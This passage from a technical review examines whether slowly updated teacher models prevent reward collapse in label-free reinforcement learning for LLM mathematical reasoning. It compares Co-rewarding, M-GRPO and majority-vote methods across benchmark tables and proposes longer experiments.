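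During training, Zhang and colleagues tracked accuracy on 5,000 MATH test questions. They plotted it for nine combinations of model and training set, six with MATH and three with DAPO-14k. Students trained with Co-rewarding-II did not collapse in any of the nine. Students rewarded for self-certainty or low entropy collapsed quickly in all of them, and those rewarded by majority vote collapsed in several.

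Other measurements of Co-rewarding-II also look healthy. Its reward rose gradually and its response length stayed moderate, whereas the majority-vote student's reward quickly hit its maximum and its responses became short.

Unlike Co-rewarding-II, Co-rewarding-I has no slow teacher. The current student votes on two wordings of each question, and the vote on one wording labels the answers to the other. Training was stable on MATH, but on DAPO-14k the second wording did not prevent collapse, even with a KL coefficient five times that of Co-rewarding-II. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the MATH questions allowed more varied rewording.

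Rewording adds little on DAPO-14k once a slow teacher supplies the labels. Co-rewarding-III, which uses both, changes the average mathematics score by at most about 0.3 points for each of the three models.

### Separating stability from peak accuracy

The benchmark tables in the same paper understate the difference in stability because they compare Co-rewarding-II with majority-vote students scored before they collapsed. The figures below are averages over MATH500, GSM8K, AMC and AIME24.

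| Training set | Model | Majority vote, before collapse (%) | Co-rewarding-II (%) | True answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Qwen2.5-3B | 46.3 | 45.9 | 46.8 |
| MATH | Qwen2.5-7B | 52.7 | 54.4 | 56.0 |
| MATH | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 47.3 | 47.0 | 48.7 |
| MATH | Qwen3-4B-Base | 55.7 | 56.2 | 58.6 |
| MATH | Qwen3-8B-Base | 58.6 | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| MATH | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 38.8 | 40.6 | 39.7 |
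| DAPO-14k | Qwen3-4B-Base | 46.9 | 58.1 | 60.6 |
| DAPO-14k | Qwen3-8B-Base | 57.9 | 61.3 | 65.0 |
| DAPO-14k | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 35.0 | 39.0 | 40.7 |

On MATH the slow teacher's lead averages 0.8 points, and majority voting does slightly better with two of the six models. These are single runs, so a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. On DAPO-14k the leads are much larger, from about 3 to 11 points.

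Even the pre-collapse scores don't completely isolate peak accuracy. About 7 of the 11 points for Qwen3-4B-Base come from GSM8K, where the majority-vote student scored only 64.06%. The same model reached 90.07% on GSM8K when it trained on MATH with its own votes as labels, so the DAPO-14k checkpoint had probably either trained too little or begun to decline. Zhang and colleagues similarly point out that a student that collapses early gets useful training from only a small part of the data. A slow teacher can thus raise the peak both by supplying better labels and by allowing more steps before accuracy starts to fall.

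Stability in mathematics did not always protect other abilities. When Qwen2.5-7B trained on MATH with Co-rewarding-II, its MMLU-Pro score fell from 44.76% to 37.45%. The score was 43.35% after training with majority voting and 41.12% with true answers. With Qwen3-8B-Base, however, the Co-rewarding-II score rose.

### Final scores in M-GRPO

Bai and colleagues measure stability more directly by scoring the last checkpoint as well as the best one. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH problems without their answers. Their baseline is SRT, in which the student votes on its own answers. GPQA Diamond is a selection of questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

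| Benchmark (%) | Start | SRT, best checkpoint | SRT, final | M-GRPO, final | M-GRPO with entropy filter, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 61.50 | 79.20 | 47.50 | 79.70 | 79.75 |
| AIME24 | 0.83 | 12.50 | 7.50 | 12.50 | 14.58 |
| AIME25 | 5.00 | 11.67 | 8.75 | 13.33 | 14.17 |
| GPQA Diamond | 34.41 | 38.26 | 28.54 | 37.94 | 39.65 |
| GPQA | 29.91 | 35.04 | 25.89 | 37.72 | 35.49 |
| LiveCodeBench | 9.61 | 19.69 | 16.12 | 27.12 | – |

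On MATH500, the SRT student ended 14 points below the starting model. M-GRPO ended slightly above SRT's best checkpoint, and nobody had to choose when to stop training. The filter made almost no difference to this score, so the slowly updated teacher was enough to keep it up.

The paper's table mistakenly labels two rows as SRT's final checkpoint. The second must be M-GRPO, because the text reports a gain of 7.43 points for M-GRPO on LiveCodeBench, which is the difference between 27.12 and 19.69. The text also reports 40.09% for M-GRPO on GPQA, which does not appear in the table, and a gain of 2.92 points on AIME24, where the table implies 2.08. These errors do not affect the MATH500 result, but they leave the size of the GPQA gain uncertain.

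The comparison of peaks is also uneven, but this time it favors SRT, whose best checkpoint comes from a run with 64 rollouts per question, while M-GRPO used 32. With 32 rollouts, SRT peaked at 74.05%. But SRT's peaks vary without a clear pattern (75.15% with 16 rollouts at the same temperature, and 76.20% with 128), so I would put little weight on a difference of a few points between single runs.

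M-GRPO also did well with very few teacher votes. It scored 77.60% on MATH500 with 8 rollouts, 6 from the student and 2 from the teacher, and 79.50% with 256 rollouts. Two votes can change a label only when the student's answers are nearly tied. If the teacher kept the 8-rollout student stable, it must have done so through close votes, which are also the first votes that a bias shared across questions would change. The filter was active in that run too, and a run with the filter but no slow teacher would show how much the filter contributed.

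### How long a student lasts on its own votes

Bai and colleagues tried to stabilise SRT by increasing the number of rollouts. This slowed the fall in accuracy but did not prevent it. More votes reduce the sampling noise in each label, but the votes still come from the current student, so they reproduce whatever bias it has acquired.

In tests by He et al., collapse instead came earlier with 32 rollouts than with fewer. A larger vote picks the student's favourite answer more reliably, which could speed up sharpening. The two groups used different models and settings, and it is unclear which effect is more general. Both agree that changing the number of rollouts does not prevent collapse.

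The limit of about 1,000 steps that He and colleagues found under their most stable settings applies to one model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They define the "model collapse step" as the step at which the accuracy of the rewards, judged against true answers, drops below 1%. It ranged from 14 to 195 across seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, trained under settings chosen to cause collapse quickly. Models that lasted longer tended to gain more from training on true answers.

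In a separate comparison that did not use slow teachers, the rewards of Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40 and those of Qwen2.5-1.5B by about step 200. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already been trained on worked reasoning, kept its reward accuracy above 80% throughout. Lasting 300 steps with a slow teacher would therefore be a large improvement for a model like Llama-3.1-8B, but no improvement for one like DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B.

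The size of the training set matters just as much. In a 600-step comparison, He and colleagues trained students on sets ranging from 32 to 16,384 questions. Each step used 32 questions, so the student saw the smallest set 600 times and the largest about once. Across three random seeds, students trained on 512 questions always collapsed, while those trained on 32 never did. The student trained on 32 questions also stayed closer to the starting model, with a final KL divergence of 0.057, about half that of the student trained on 512.

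A small training set is therefore a poor test of a slow teacher, because the student would probably be stable without a slow teacher. Zhang and colleagues ran this kind of test by training directly on the 83 AMC questions. The table gives results over 64 responses per question.

| Model | Labels from | Average accuracy (%) | At least one correct response (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Student's own vote | 44.35 | 85.54 |
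| Qwen2.5-7B | Slow teacher | 41.64 | 87.95 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Student's own vote | 51.36 | 85.54 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Slow teacher | 49.28 | 91.57 |

The slow teacher lowered average accuracy by two to three points. It left more questions with at least one correct response, but only two more for the first model and five more for the second. Both changes are expected from a teacher that slows sharpening. When collapse is not a threat, slower sharpening can simply mean slower learning.

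### Run length and the teacher's memory

Step counts from different papers are hard to compare because batch sizes differ, so the next table also gives the approximate number of passes through the training data.

| Experiment | Labels from | Steps | Passes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafayat and colleagues, DAPO | Student's own vote | 1,200 | 1.1 | Collapsed |
| He and colleagues, DAPO, most stable settings | Student's own vote | about 1,000 | about 4 | Collapsed |
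| Zhang and colleagues, DAPO-14k | Slow teacher | 300–330 | 2.7–3.0 | Stable |
| Zhang and colleagues, MATH | Slow teacher | 170–220 | 2.9–3.8 | Stable |

Measured in passes over the training data, the Co-rewarding-II runs are not much shorter than the run in which He and colleagues' most stable student collapsed. But the number of passes is not a reliable predictor of collapse either, since Shafayat and colleagues' student collapsed after little more than one. The safest comparison is between students in the same paper, trained with the same data and batch size. In Zhang and colleagues' DAPO-14k experiments, the majority-vote students collapsed before the run ended, and the students with a slowly updated teacher did not.

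That rules out a teacher with no effect, but not one that only delays collapse. In the small model of the previous section, a decay of 0.99 slows the growth of an error by a factor of about 1.5 to 3, and a decay of 0.999 by a factor of about 3 to 8. If a majority-vote student collapsed at step 100, a threefold delay would move the collapse to step 300, about when the DAPO-14k runs stop.

Another reason for caution is that the teacher has almost stopped changing by the end of a run. If the student picks up a lasting error at step 200 of 300, only about 9% of it has reached the teacher's weights by the end, assuming one update per step. The error has therefore had little chance to affect the teacher's labels.

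A longer run on the same schedule would be a harder test. If a lasting error appears halfway through a 300-step run, about 25% of it reaches the teacher by the end. When the same decay curve is stretched over 1,200 steps, about 68% does. A result from 300 steps therefore doesn't necessarily hold for 1,200, even though the decay starts and ends at the same values.

Bai and colleagues' result is a harder test in this respect if they used their example decay of 0.99 throughout, since such a teacher absorbs 95% of a lasting error in about 300 steps. M-GRPO was still at its best when SRT had lost more than 30 points. However, the SRT student still answered nearly half the MATH500 questions correctly, so it had not collapsed completely as students did elsewhere, and M-GRPO had not been tested long beyond that point. The M-GRPO student's entropy was also still falling, though more gradually than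 SRT's. This alone is not a sign of trouble, because entropy also falls in successful training where the rewards come from true answers.

### Repeated updates on old rollouts

In an experiment by He and colleagues, accuracy fell to zero when the model was trained for 1,024 updates on one set of initial votes. This result is not evidence against a slow teacher. The labels were fixed, so they could not drift, and the collapse probably came from over-optimisation of old rollouts, which never contained the student's new behaviour. A slow teacher would not have prevented this, because it can only discourage answers that appear in the rollouts it labels. Some of the fixed labels were presumably also wrong. Repeating the experiment with true answers and the same old rollouts would show how much those errors mattered.

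Training programs often split a batch of rollouts into mini-batches and make one update for each. He and colleagues found that very small mini-batches, which mean many updates per batch, made collapse happen earlier. In a test of a slow teacher, the students being compared should therefore make the same number of updates per batch. Otherwise, a difference caused by old samples could be mistaken for a difference between teachers.

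### An independent comparison

The name "Co-rewarding" covers methods with and without a slow teacher, which can mislead anyone looking for independent tests. The "Co-Reward" in He and colleagues' survey of methods is the version with reworded questions. An August 2026 test that trained "CoReward" for ten epochs also used that version, so it doesn't show whether a slow teacher prevents collapse.

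Wang and colleagues, in their September 2026 work discussed earlier on averaging advantages over many possible groups, tested the version with an averaged teacher. They compared four models, and for Qwen3-8B-Base they also varied the training data and the algorithm, using GSPO and REINFORCE++ as alternatives to GRPO. The last two columns show results with their advantage-averaging method added to each source of labels. All figures are average accuracy over eight benchmarks.

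| Setting | Own vote (%) | Slow teacher (%) | Own vote, averaged advantages (%) | Slow teacher, averaged advantages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 18.4 | 18.4 | 20.4 | 20.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 27.0 | 27.1 | 28.9 | 30.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 34.5 | 34.9 | 37.1 | 38.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.5 | 24.2 | 25.2 | 26.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, GSPO | 35.8 | 37.3 | 38.1 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, REINFORCE++ | 32.8 | 33.9 | 36.4 | 37.5 |
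| Qwen3-8B-Base, Open-RS data | 34.0 | 35.3 | 36.2 | 37.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, MATH data | 33.2 | 34.3 | 35.5 | 36.2 |

The slow teacher never did worse than the student's own vote. Its lead was between 0 and 1.5 points without averaged advantages and between 0.4 and 1.2 points with them. Any one of these differences could be chance, but chance is less likely to explain why none of them favored the student's vote. Averaged advantages improved results more than the slow teacher did in every row, so noise in a single vote seems to have hurt these students more than the lack of a slow teacher.

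This is decent evidence that a slow teacher improves accuracy a little before collapse, but weak evidence about collapse itself. The main runs lasted only 211 steps, at a third of Zhang and colleagues' learning rate. Steps multiplied by learning rate is a rough measure of how far the weights could move, and by that measure they could move about a quarter as far as in a 300-step Co-rewarding-II run.

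The scores also come from each student's best checkpoint, so they don't reflect any later drop. Several baselines rose and then fell sharply during training, including both methods that reward token probabilities.

### Runs that would count as evidence

A convincing test would first train the student with rewards from its own vote, on well over 512 questions, to find out when that model collapses. The slow-teacher runs would then last perhaps ten times as long, and the researchers would report the final checkpoint rather than one chosen using true answers. This would take a lot of computation, because 3,000 steps at Zhang and colleagues' batch size would require about six million responses, half of them from the teacher.

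If lag only postpones collapse, the time of collapse should depend on the decay. For example, a student that collapses after 300 steps of training on its own votes might last 600 with a decay of 0.99 and 1,500 with 0.999. If the students with averaged teachers collapsed in that order while a student with a frozen teacher, trained in the same way, stayed stable, the obvious explanation would be that the students' errors were returning to them through the averaged teachers.

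Evidence for prevention has to come from late in a run, when the starting model no longer protects the labels. The starting model's share of the teacher falls below 1% after 459 steps with a constant decay of 0.99, but only after about 4,600 steps with 0.999. The evidence should also come after the student's answers to most training questions have settled, because in the small model a common bias stops growing once they have.

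Even then, the result would apply to only one data set size, because more questions give a shared bias more time to grow. Repeating the test with larger sets would show whether a given decay stops being safe at some size, and whether updating the teacher more slowly raises that size.

Shorter runs could also be informative if researchers tracked the teacher's answers as well as the student's accuracy. If a constant answer were spreading through the teacher, the same few numbers should receive a growing share of votes on unrelated questions. If accuracy declined while the answers stayed varied, the more likely cause would be wrong majorities on individual questions, which a slow teacher leaves in place. Rising label accuracy would not be enough to rule out a later collapse, since a majority-vote student's labels also improve for a while before they fail.
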